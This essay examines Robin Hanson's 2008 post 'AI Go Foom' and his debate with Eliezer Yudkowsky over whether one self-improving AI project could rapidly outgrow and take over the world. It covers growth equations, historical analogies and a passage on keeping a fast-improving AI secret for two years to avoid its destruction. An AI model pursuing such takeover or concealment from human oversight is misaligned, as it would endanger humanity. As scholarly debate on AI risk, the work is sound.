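# Robin Hanson's "AI Go Foom" and the scenario of a small AI project taking over the world

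## What does "AI Go Foom" say, and how did it come to be written?

"AI Go Foom" is a short blog post that the economist Robin Hanson published in November 2008. It restates an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a single computer able to improve itself might go from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world in a few days. Hanson thought this very unlikely, and wrote the summary to have a definite claim to disagree with.

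From 2006 to 2009, according to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hanson and Yudkowsky were the principal contributors to Overcoming Bias, a blog about systematic mistakes in reasoning. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. He thought about the future mainly by studying economic growth. Yudkowsky worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on how to build an AI whose goals would be good for people.

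The idea they argued over is older than their blog. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. When Hanson seemed to treat the idea as Yudkowsky's own, Yudkowsky credited Good in a comment reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the book that collects their posts.

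Such an explosion works through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements. Getting better at chess doesn't make a program a better learner, but a program that gets better at designing AI, and then works on its own design, brings more skill to each new round. "Foom", which imitates the sound of something bursting into flame, refers to the most abrupt version, also called a "hard takeoff", in which one system improves itself so fast that its ability rises sharply over hours to weeks. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*, progress then moves at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and continues well past the human level before it meets physical limits.

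### The text of the post

Hanson began "AI Go Foom" by quoting the end of his earlier post, *Setting The Stage* (2008), where he had said it was up to Yudkowsky to show why anyone should expect hand-coded AI to come soon, and to come as "a single suddenly super-powerful AI". Programmers would write hand-coded AI from their own insights into how thinking works. Hanson guessed that the rival route, brain emulation, would get there first. An emulation is a computer copy of a particular human brain that behaves as the original would. Hanson wrote that since his demand "didn't prod a response", he would have to summarize Yudkowsky's argument himself.

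The summary is three short paragraphs long and begins with the claim that a machine intelligence can rewrite all of its source code and redesign all of its hardware. People could in principle alter their brains just as freely, but they understand their brains too poorly, so they mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. All else equal, machines therefore have an advantage at improving themselves.

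The next step in the argument is that a mind with no arbitrary limit on its capacity can probably keep improving itself indefinitely if it concentrates on doing so. It improves slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter. The rate also depends on how many of its own parts it can usefully change, and a machine can change more than a brain can. So, again all else equal, the machine's intelligence must grow faster than a human brain's.

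In the last paragraph, the system with the faster growth rate eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If its advantage in growth is large enough, a single computer could go from below human intelligence to "so smart it could take over the world" within a few days. Compound interest works the same way. If one dollar keeps doubling every day, it will overtake a million dollars that double every fifteen years in about twenty days, so its small start delays it only a little.

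Hanson ended the summary with "QED" and asked Yudkowsky whether it was close enough to be worth answering and, if not, whether he could suggest something closer.

The post contains no objections, so someone who read it alone would learn almost nothing about what Hanson thought was wrong with the argument. It also mentions no small project and no basement. In the post, "a single computer" takes over the world, and Hanson gives it no owner, staff or budget. The post also leaves out half of his own demand, which was to explain why hand-coded AI should come *soon*. Its three paragraphs describe only what would happen once such a machine existed.

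The post is therefore good evidence of how Hanson understood Yudkowsky in November 2008, but weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a rather different version, apologized for writing it in a rush, and said the matter needed its own post.

### The date, and the exchange around it

The post is dated 10 November 2008 in the book version, which cannot be right if the book's other dates are correct. Hanson opens by quoting the last sentence of *Setting The Stage*, which is dated 18 November in the book, and complains that it has already gone unanswered.

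The quotation alone shows only that one of the two dates is wrong. Readers of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, later went back through the debate one post at a time, and their notice for "AI Go Foom" gives 19 November. The neighbouring notices roughly fit that date. *[SEQ RERUN] Abstraction, Not Analogy* gives 19 November for a post that comes two chapters earlier in the book, and *[SEQ RERUN] Whence Your Abstractions?* gives 20 November for the chapter immediately before. That last date looks a day too late, but that post went up about an hour after midnight by the site's clock, so a difference in time zones would explain it. The best-supported date is 19 November, and the "10" is probably a misprint for "19".

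By then the two had been disagreeing for at least a year. On 11 November 2007, on the SL4 mailing list, they argued about whether brain emulation or designed AI was the more likely route, but did not discuss an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had ever first reproduced a useful natural effect by imitating biology at a low level, without understanding why it worked. He pointed out that cars do not emulate the biochemistry of horses. In *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, Hanson (2007) admitted that he knew of no important case. But he replied that people do port software and copy recordings they don't understand, and that a car was never an attempt to reproduce what a complicated system computes.

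Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the subject in June 2008, when Hanson wrote about earlier jumps in the rate of economic growth and Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with what he called a "down payment" on his views. Their book prints Yudkowsky's June post directly after "AI Go Foom", so it looks like a reply, although it is five months older.

Hanson began the November round with four posts, published between 12 and 16 November. Three of them discuss UberTool, an imaginary firm whose tools improve one another until it can take over the world, and the last lists factors that decide how far the best of several competing firms will pull ahead of the rest. In *Setting The Stage*, published on 18 November, he put the chance of a sudden leap by one hand-coded AI at under 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Yudkowsky made his comment about I. J. Good on this post, and Hanson's reply explains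 why he wrote "AI Go Foom". He found the earlier descriptions of a hard takeoff "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the work of growth economists, and wanted to know which presentation Yudkowsky thought best so that he could criticize it.

Yudkowsky kept writing over the next day or so, about the origin of life and how to decide which events belong in the same category. He saw these topics as groundwork for his argument. Hanson was still waiting for the argument, and on 19 November he wrote it out himself.

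Sources differ on whether "AI Go Foom" opened the debate. It is the first post in the part of the book called "Main Sequence", and LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the posts in the same order, after a prologue of nine. *[SEQ RERUN] A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* treats the four posts of 12 to 16 November and "Setting The Stage" as background from the week or so before, and starts the rerun proper with Hanson's "Abstraction, Not Analogy". In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), Hanson dated the debate on the blog from June to December 2008, which puts "AI Go Foom" near the end. It can fairly be called only the first attempt in the November exchange to set down the disputed argument from start to finish.

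The posts continued until the middle of December, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. On 29 June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, but Hanson discounted the result because, he said, contrarians usually win such debates. MIRI published the book in 2013, with a transcript of the debate and a long technical report by Yudkowsky. Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 after reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the same scenario. He and Yudkowsky had one more exchange in 2017.

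### Where the small project and the basement come from

Hanson did mention a small group four days before "AI Go Foom". His *Friendly Teams* (2008), which the book dates to 15 November, ends by noting that some people worry about "a small team of AI minds, or even a single mind" that rapidly improves itself and takes over the world. The small human teams in the post are UberTool's staff and the group around the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which Hanson offers as comparisons. He asks why anyone should find the AI story reasonable if the same story about a firm is not.

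The word "local" came from Yudkowsky. In a comment on 16 November, he complained that Hanson should have called a post "Local vs. Global Takeoff", and in December he wrote of a "local foom". Hanson gave the fullest definition in his 2014 post, which described a "local explosion". In this scenario, one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds one machine. At first, a single person with ordinary tools can usually beat the machine, but within a short time, such as weeks, it can easily take over the entire world. "AI Go Foom" had described a lone computer and a timescale of days. The 2014 definition changes the days to weeks and adds the project and its share of the world's resources.

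The word "basement" is harder to trace. It does not appear in "AI Go Foom", "Friendly Teams" or "Setting The Stage". *Tracing the steps* uses the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for the scenario Yudkowsky defended in 2011, but this is a second-hand account and leaves open who coined the phrase. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) uses it for a family of scenarios, common "a decade or two ago", in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. He links "basement" specifically to the system needing very little computing power. "Basement project" is thus a name given to the scenario after the 2008 post.

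### Fast, local, and able to take over

Hanson's 2014 definition makes three claims, and the 2008 summary makes the same three less explicitly. The first is that an AI's abilities rise enormously within days or weeks. The second is that this happens inside a single project while everybody else stays roughly where they were. The third is that the project's lead is big enough, and of the right kind, for it to overcome the rest of the world. Some of these claims could be true without the others, as both men's own words show.

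Hanson also expected growth to speed up sharply. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 18 November 2008, he wrote that the next great jump in growth would take a few years at most once it began, and that the world economy would then double every week to month. In 2014 he again allowed that smarter machines might speed up growth greatly and unevenly. But he did not accept that growth would be so uneven that one project left everyone else behind. Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's position had the foom taking a few days, but Yudkowsky wrote on 11 December 2008 that his argument would still hold if it took two years.

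Hanson replied, in the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, that if a foom took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. So a project could be improving very fast, with no rival near it, and still fail to gain power. Yudkowsky answered that they were still discussing a local foom, and that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

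The claim about power also concerns only what the machine *could* do. Yudkowsky had insisted on this point in November, when he thought Hanson was using "unfriendly" to mean "dominant". He objected that a single mind might be stronger than anything else and still not go around killing people or telling them what to do.

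## Does self-improvement lead to an explosion?

Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's argument uses the phrase "all else equal" twice, and most of the dispute about the speed of self-improvement is over what is assumed to stay equal.

The ability to rewrite its own code might not give a machine an advantage, because it might understand itself as poorly as people understand their brains. Hanson pointed this out in June 2008, writing that a system that can change how it thinks need not have "the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

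In the summary, a mind's progress then speeds up as it gets smarter, "all else equal", which here means that the next improvement is about as easy to find as the last one. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the mind's ability to find them, its progress slows down even though it is getting smarter.

The last premise, that the faster grower eventually wins, is true as long as both growth rates last, but catching up can take a long time. Something that grows 3% a year, and starts out a million times smaller than a rival growing 2% a year, needs about 1,400 years to catch up. To catch up in days, the machine must grow enormously faster than everything else. The summary includes this only as a condition and gives no reason to expect it.

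### Flat or foom

In comments reprinted under the post, Yudkowsky said his thesis was about the history of "optimization", and he did not defend the comparison with brains. By optimization he meant any process that finds rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones, as natural selection and engineers do. In the past the improver stayed much the same while its products got better, but an AI that spends much of its effort on becoming a better improver feeds its output back into the process. Yudkowsky expected the resulting curve to be "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

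He illustrated the feedback with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant 10 metres a minute, it goes 100 metres in ten minutes, and a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If its speed is instead proportional to the distance it has covered, so that it moves at 10 metres a minute at the 10-metre mark and 20 at the 20-metre mark, the graph is an exponential. The distance then doubles about every 42 seconds, and ten minutes after passing the 10-metre mark the wheelbarrow is 220 kilometres away.

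An exponential need not be a foom, though, since money in a savings account grows exponentially too. A slightly more general equation shows what else could happen:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the AI's ability and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the pace, and p determines how strongly the AI's present ability affects further improvement. The equation is only an illustration, because nobody in the 2008 debate had measured p and there was no agreed unit for I. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) analyses the same equation, with r in place of p, as the usual starting point for recent models of self-improving AI.

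Suppose the AI's first doubling in ability takes a year. Later doublings then take the following times:

| p | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 512 years | straight line |
| ½ | 1.4 years | 23 years | quadratic |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | exponential |
| 2 | 6 months | 17 hours | hyperbola, infinite after 2 years |

When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. When p is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. No real machine can become infinitely capable, so the equation must stop describing the machine before then.

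Improvement can also slow down much more sharply than in any row of the table. Suppose an AI has an ability of 10 units and works at a speed proportional to its ability, but each additional unit takes twice as much work as the last. If the first additional unit takes ten days, the second takes 18 and the third 33. The tenth takes more than seven years, even though the AI is nearly twice as able by then as when it started. The AI gets smarter at every step, but its ability would look flat from outside.

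The result depends partly on the unit of measurement. Ord points out that chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Hanson and Yudkowsky had not agreed on what an "equal step" in intelligence is, which they needed to do before arguing about whether such steps get harder.

Yudkowsky thought the middle cases very unlikely. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from early December 2008, he wrote that a self-improving system would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns to pass through the "soft takeoff keyhole". The equation partly supports him, since only one value of p produces steady exponential growth. But nearby values come close to it. With p at 0.9, the tenth doubling takes less than twice as long as the first, and with p at 1.1 it takes a little over half as long. Over those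 ten doublings, ability grows a thousandfold in both cases without stalling or exploding.

A reader of the post called the choice between flat and foom a false dichotomy, because the growth constant could have any value. Yudkowsky replied to a similar complaint that people consider only a narrow range of speeds normal, and an AI has no particular reason to fall within it. That is a better argument, but it's about the value of the growth constant, and it makes a foom no more likely than very slow growth. It also doesn't address how the process starts. As another commenter objected, people would do the early work of improving the AI, and it would depend on the human economy for its parts, so improvement would begin at a human pace.

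Ord adds that each round of improvement takes time, whether to train the next model or to manufacture the next chip, and the smooth equation leaves this out. He proves that growth can head for infinity in a finite time only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero fast enough, and he thinks that length will probably reach a minimum first. Growth could then speed up from a human pace to a much faster exponential and finally level off. Speed would still be a concern without an explosion, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

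### The protected level, and two programs that stalled

In a June 2008 essay, Yudkowsky explained why he expected feedback to matter so much. He distinguished the "object level", the things being improved, from the "meta level", the process that improves them. A cat is on the object level. The meta level behind it is natural selection, a cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that is far simpler than a cat. New animals make further new animals possible, but they almost never change how natural selection works. Yudkowsky compared this to someone who leaps from island to island, each better than the last, but never gets new legs.

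Yudkowsky called a process of improvement "protected" if its products don't change how it works. Evolution rarely changes its own workings, though sexual reproduction, which itself evolved, was an exception. Human discoveries also build on one another, but the brains that make them have the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. Writing and science improve how people think, though not very deeply. Inventing Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not give its inventor a mind that followed it. An AI that could redesign itself down to the machine code would have no protected part. Yudkowsky thought a weak AI would achieve nothing with this ability, just as a chimpanzee would achieve nothing if told to rewrite its brain. With a strong enough AI, he thought, progress over time would look nothing like Earth's history so far.

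Each small gain might take exponentially more rewriting, as in the example with doubling difficulty. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had pushed on the human line with roughly constant force, and that each further improvement does not seem to have taken exponentially more time. This is evidence against steeply diminishing returns between something like a chimpanzee and a human, but much weaker evidence about intelligence above the human level, where an AI would have to make most of its gains. The force may not have been constant either, because cleverness is more useful to an animal whose rivals are also getting cleverer. In *New report* (2013), Yudkowsky interpreted the growth of hominid brains more cautiously. He took it as evidence that extra brain had come to bring greater benefits for survival and reproduction, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved, and not as a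 direct measure of how intelligence rises with brain size.

Programs that could improve themselves already existed in 2008, and none had caused an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky discussed two kinds in *Recursion, Magic*. One is the optimizing compiler, which translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster without changing what it computes. When it compiles its own source code, the result is a faster compiler that makes the same improvements, so a second pass gains nothing. *Sustained Strong Recursion* likens this to buying a single bond and never reinvesting the interest.

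A compiler that normally runs out of time before trying every improvement does a little better, because the faster version can try more of them. Yudkowsky supposed that the first pass makes it 20% faster. Each later gain is only a fifth of the one before, so the total reaches 24% after the second pass and 24.8% after the third, and never gets past 25%.

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, was a more serious attempt. It worked with rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", and it had rules for changing rules, including themselves. It designed circuits, as well as fleets that won a championship in the war game Traveller, though it had never played a human before. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than either humans or natural selection. Yet it ran out of useful changes, even with Lenat helping by pruning its rules. Yudkowsky thought this was because it changed itself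 either blindly or by simple procedures, and lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the bad options. One reader complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which had led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to give a computer millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge, mostly by hand.

EURISKO had full access to its own rules and still stalled. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement is "flat below a certain threshold", but it fits Hanson's doubts equally well. Yudkowsky could not say where the threshold was, so no number of stalled programs could have counted as evidence against his claim.

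### Hanson's test against history

Hanson replied to the June essay the day it appeared, in a post called "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He objected that Yudkowsky was relying on a new, untested theory, whereas economists had spent a long time working out what drives innovation. He then tried to test the theory himself, reasoning that if changes to the meta level matter most, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, less with cells, sex, writing and science, and least with everything else.

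Hanson didn't think the historical record showed self-improvement leading to an explosion. The last three great accelerations, which came with the first humans, farming and industry, were roughly similar in size. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve crops. Hanson thought farming came from a slow accumulation of knowledge about plants and animals. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, and he guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense enough economy could support.

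Yudkowsky felt "overinterpreted", as he had not been thinking of farming when he wrote the essay. He now suggested that farming mattered because it fed many more brains and eventually supported specialists. In November he added that population and output are poor measures of how fast designs improve. A new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better but need 10% more energy, so there would be fewer wolves as it replaced the old kind.

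The point about wolves is fair, but it also weakens the argument. Hanson had already asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to speed up growth if past ones had no visible connection with past accelerations. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson said he hoped the theory could be connected to other data if it could not be connected to the historical record. Yudkowsky answered that he needed a close fit to history only to predict a doubling time. He thought a rough fit was enough to ask whether an AI's growth would fall in the narrow range that allows a soft takeoff. Yudkowsky's evidence therefore supports a large change of pace much better than it supports a change within days.

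### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson gave a numerical forecast in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. The article divides history into growth modes, long periods of roughly steady growth that end in a jump to a faster rate. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years once they farmed. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth was therefore some 250 times faster under farming than under hunting and gathering, and 60 times faster under industry than under farming.

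He based his forecast of a doubling every week to month on another jump of that size, though his printed figures give between three weeks and three months. Each earlier mode had lasted for seven to nine doublings and industry had already had ten, which suggested that the next jump was overdue. A comparison with the much older era of brain growth put the jump at around 2075. If it came on as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling yearly within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

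Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines that could do most human mental work. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap artificial workers would affect the whole economy at once. Factories could make them far faster than parents and schools can produce people, and they would get cheaper as computers do. None of this requires a machine to redesign its own mind, or even to be smarter than a person.

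Yudkowsky objected to relying here on the outside view, which predicts from the record of similar cases, rather than the inside view, which works through the causes of the case at hand. He accepted that the outside view does better for ordinary human projects, where people are too optimistic. But human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced the trends of the industrial age, and he argued that those trends would be a poor guide if minds running a million times faster took over the work. Similarly, nobody should expect Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, to keep its old pace once superintelligent machines design the chips. It seemed absurd to him to predict the same one-month doubling time whether the next great invention was a superintelligence or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points.

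Hanson replied that his estimate covered the next big innovation, whatever it was, and that different innovations might well bring different rates. He also disliked the contrast between deep causes and surface trends. He argued that every comparison keeps some features and ignores others, and that growth economists had tested their choices of features over decades. Yudkowsky thought that putting self-improving AI in the same category as farming and industry came close to assuming the conclusion.

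Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about the weakness of the other's method. Hanson was extrapolating from two well-documented jumps and some older ones that he himself called very speculative, and he gave a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky reasoned from causes that progress should speed up, but by his own account he could not work out by how much using that method.

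They did not disagree much about speed. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which would be as strange to live through as most versions of a foom. But a machine that doubles its abilities every month does not get ahead of a world that is doubling just as fast.

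## Why did Hanson doubt that one small project could outrun the world?

Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that most people who rejected his scenario objected to the "fast" part, and that Hanson objected to the "local" part. That disagreement explains the odds in *Setting The Stage*, where Hanson put the chance of a sudden leap by one hand-coded AI under 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it over 10%. Yudkowsky called a fast, local rise in ability "likely".

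They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. Hanson's low figure may partly reflect his guess that brain emulation would come first. But he also had reasons to doubt that any one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

### A firm that improves its own tools

Hanson first considered a version of the scenario without AI. An imaginary firm, UberTool, has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another in a loop. It plans to spend millions on running this loop, selling a few minor patents but keeping its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more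 than three in history had noticeably changed the growth of the world economy.

Of the people Hanson knew of, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying to outrun the world with a small project. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, and so better at building computer tools. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. Engelbart understood what computers could do for their users years before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The team's tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have visited the future and seen modern software. A good tool needs thousands of small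 insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but he explained the failure differently. A word processor makes typing easier, but most of the work of writing happens in parts of the brain that software can't access. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. His team also relied on outsiders for most of its progress. If a group produces only 1% of the advances it uses, improving its methods by 50% speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%.

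To pull away from the world, then, a project must do most of the work behind its own progress. Yudkowsky thought this would be possible if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the world's intellectual labour. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he himself wrote that the question was whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could go foom relative to human society.

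His explanation fits Engelbart's case well, but it also requires a lot of an AI. Until the AI can replace most of the outside engineers it depends on, its owners are in much the same position as Engelbart.

### How large a lead can grow

On 16 November 2008 Hanson listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best of several competing firms will beat the others. The lead grows if the firms start with very unequal resources, if each win makes the next one easier, or if the winner can seize something valuable with little effort and defend it. It also grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices. If only one lawnmower maker picks the right engine, for example, it may end up far ahead. But when quality depends on hundreds of small choices, every maker will get some of them right, and the mowers will be of similar quality.

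Other factors shrink a lead. When firms buy parts from one another, one firm's success also benefits its suppliers. Above all, information leaks, and the more competitors can learn about the leader's methods, the more they will copy. Shared standards make the copied ideas easier to use.

Hanson used information leaks to explain why some winners in history took everything and others did not. Today's life seems to have wiped out every trace of other life on Earth, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. In both cases the losers had no practical way to copy the winners. The first farmers and industrialists got much smaller leads because their neighbours could watch and imitate them, and Hanson expected information to keep leaking.

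Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. He thought that competitors with very different designs will get more unequal results, and that it matters how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own work, which he called "recursivity". He used recursivity and the advantage that earlier wins give to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart had shared with fellow scientists. Hanson was not sure what recursivity meant, and he did not see why early wins should help an AI more than they help a human team with good tools.

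### The first replicator and the chimpanzees

When Hanson offered Engelbart as a test case, Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two in which a takeover of the world had succeeded, the first replicator and the human brain.

The first replicator was a molecule, or perhaps a set of molecules, that happened to copy itself. All its copies together probably weighed less than any mountain of the time. But some copies contained errors, and some of those errors produced better replicators, which then varied in turn. Yudkowsky thought this search through possible designs mattered far more than the amount of material. If so, a process that searches much better than its rivals can beat them even if it starts out tiny.

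His second example is the subject of *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue he published on 23 November 2008. Two onlookers who have never seen an intelligence argue about what the first talking humans might achieve. The Skeptic points out that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with these humans and concludes that chimpanzees will be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Skeptic also appeals to the economic law of comparative advantage, under which trade can benefit both sides even if one is worse at everything. The Believer answers that nothing a chimpanzee can give in return will ever be worth the effort of explaining an idea to it.

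Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind because useful genes do not cross between species. Among humans, innovations have also spread by imitation and communication, which has limited how much the first to have them could gain. He asked what barrier would stop this from happening with AI. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious, because a human cannot install an improved brain algorithm or faster neurons. That explains why people would fall behind, but Hanson wanted to know why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the other AIs. He told Yudkowsky that this was "the key point on which we've been waiting".

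Yudkowsky told a reader that the dialogue's main point was to show how surprising intelligence would have seemed before it existed, and he did not treat it as proof. The replicator and the brain show that something can start tiny and take over the planet. They are weaker evidence that a single project could do so, because life and humanity both took over as growing populations whose members inherited or learned what had worked for others.

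### Can unlike minds trade improvements?

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer on 3 December 2008. He argued that someone writing a new AI program at the time could get raw data, such as a collection of chess games, but could not buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. The programs' designs differed so much that each had to do its own learning.

He expected more advanced AIs to have the same trouble. Suppose two of them see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. Even if they started from identical source code, their thoughts about apples are now effectively in different languages. Trading thoughts is harder still if their designs also differ, and trading changes to the code itself is just as hard. An AI can therefore improve itself far more easily than it can sell the improvement to another AI, so the gains stay with the AI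 that made them.

Sufficiently sophisticated minds could get around this by explaining the general idea behind an improvement. But Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to follow such an explanation would already understand how to design AIs and so be capable of a foom. Trade would therefore start too late to prevent a local foom.

Yudkowsky contrasted this with the future he took Hanson to expect, in which many specialized AIs, each at or above the human level in its own field, trade knowledge and skills and grow together with the rest of the economy. He thought this would not happen. A program can beat people at chess in an inhuman, specialized way, but he thought that doing biological research as people do would take a whole mind, which could then learn many other jobs. He compared a program that could do only biological research to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

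Hanson answered three days later that new technologies usually begin in "a dizzying variety of styles" and then settle on a few standards. Some early cars ran on steam, for example, and some cities sent mail through pneumatic tubes. People with grand visions of AI still had incompatible designs, while commercial software makers tried much harder to follow standards and share code. He expected groups that shared their improvements to beat loners who started from scratch.

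Yudkowsky was right about the programs of 2008, but he used them to predict how a future industry would behave. If commercial AI developers settled on similar designs, as Hanson expected, the barrier that Yudkowsky expected to keep improvements within one project would largely disappear.

### Knowledge or design

On 7 December Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", and that this came down to the relative importance of a system's "architecture" and its "content". Architecture is the system's most important and least modular features, which are hard to change separately. Content is its many small modular features, including what it knows. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share much of it, the whole AI industry may grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. A local foom needs one group to make big architectural gains in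 quick succession.

Hanson's favourite example of the importance of content was Cyc, the common-sense database that Douglas Lenat turned to after EURISKO. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat blamed AI's slow progress on computers' lack of common sense, which his team had been building Cyc to supply since 1984. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that researchers overrated architecture, and Hanson found this reasonable. Lenat thought AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, so people had to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and ask questions for itself. Hanson praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration", but added that it still held only a small fraction of common sense, which gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

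Yudkowsky considered nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake. His test was to replace every English word in a program with a random symbol and see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but Cyc would be left with little more than counting and some simple logic. Hanson objected that a person whose every word became a random symbol could not hold a conversation either. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. He thought intelligence was the ability to learn many things and came mostly from architecture and a few deep insights.

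Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky asked whether human babies didn't develop that way. Hanson replied that a baby's genes already contain much about which patterns to look for, and adults then direct its attention and tell it things. He thought an AI would likewise have to inherit much of what humanity had learned.

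Hanson also calculated that twenty deep insights into architecture, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would improve it a millionfold, and he thought even that was "nowhere near enough". In his own years in AI, he had seen many variations on a few old designs, in systems that had too little content.

Yudkowsky's case for large gains rested on the flaws of the human brain. Evolution produced it without foresight, its neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and people waste most of their scientific effort on red herrings and silly ideas. He thought correcting this waste alone would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson accepted that evolution had probably left substantial improvements to be found, but he objected that someone who can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy may have no idea how to make a car.

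In 2010 Hanson made the same point about cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars, mostly because of how people had organized the city, and nobody fully understood how it worked. Yet nobody fears that a few geniuses will discover the theory of cities, build a perfect city and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work well because people have got a great many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

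### Faster than everyone else together

Hanson put the argument most simply in 2014, after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom described one project whose system rises from below the level of a single person to above that of all humanity. Bostrom thought this would more likely take minutes to years than decades. Unless projects worked together beforehand, he expected the leading one to get far enough ahead to rule the world, because the gaps between rivals would be like the years or decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets.

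Hanson took "intelligence" to mean being good at many mental tasks, which requires many good modules, each doing a separate piece of mental work. Evolution has filled human brains with well-tuned modules, and programmers have slowly built up libraries of software modules. A system much better than the world at innovating in general would need much better versions of perhaps thousands of modules. Hanson thought this was far more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

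The rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate, and any feedback that speeds up software development speeds it up for everyone. Hanson asked what could give one small project such a huge advantage. Secrecy might stop others from building on its work, but it would also deprive the project of the revenue it needed to grow.

Hanson compared Bostrom's picture to what someone in the year 1000 might imagine after hearing that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful and that it involved iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry, waves it about in the city square and commands everyone to bow down. In reality, industry took thousands of inventions, and thousands of people run it in thousands of places. One reader replied that some of the fastest changes came from a new way of looking at a problem, as when the shipping container reorganized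 world trade without any new ships or trucks. But the container changed trade because the whole shipping industry adopted it, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Bostrom's.

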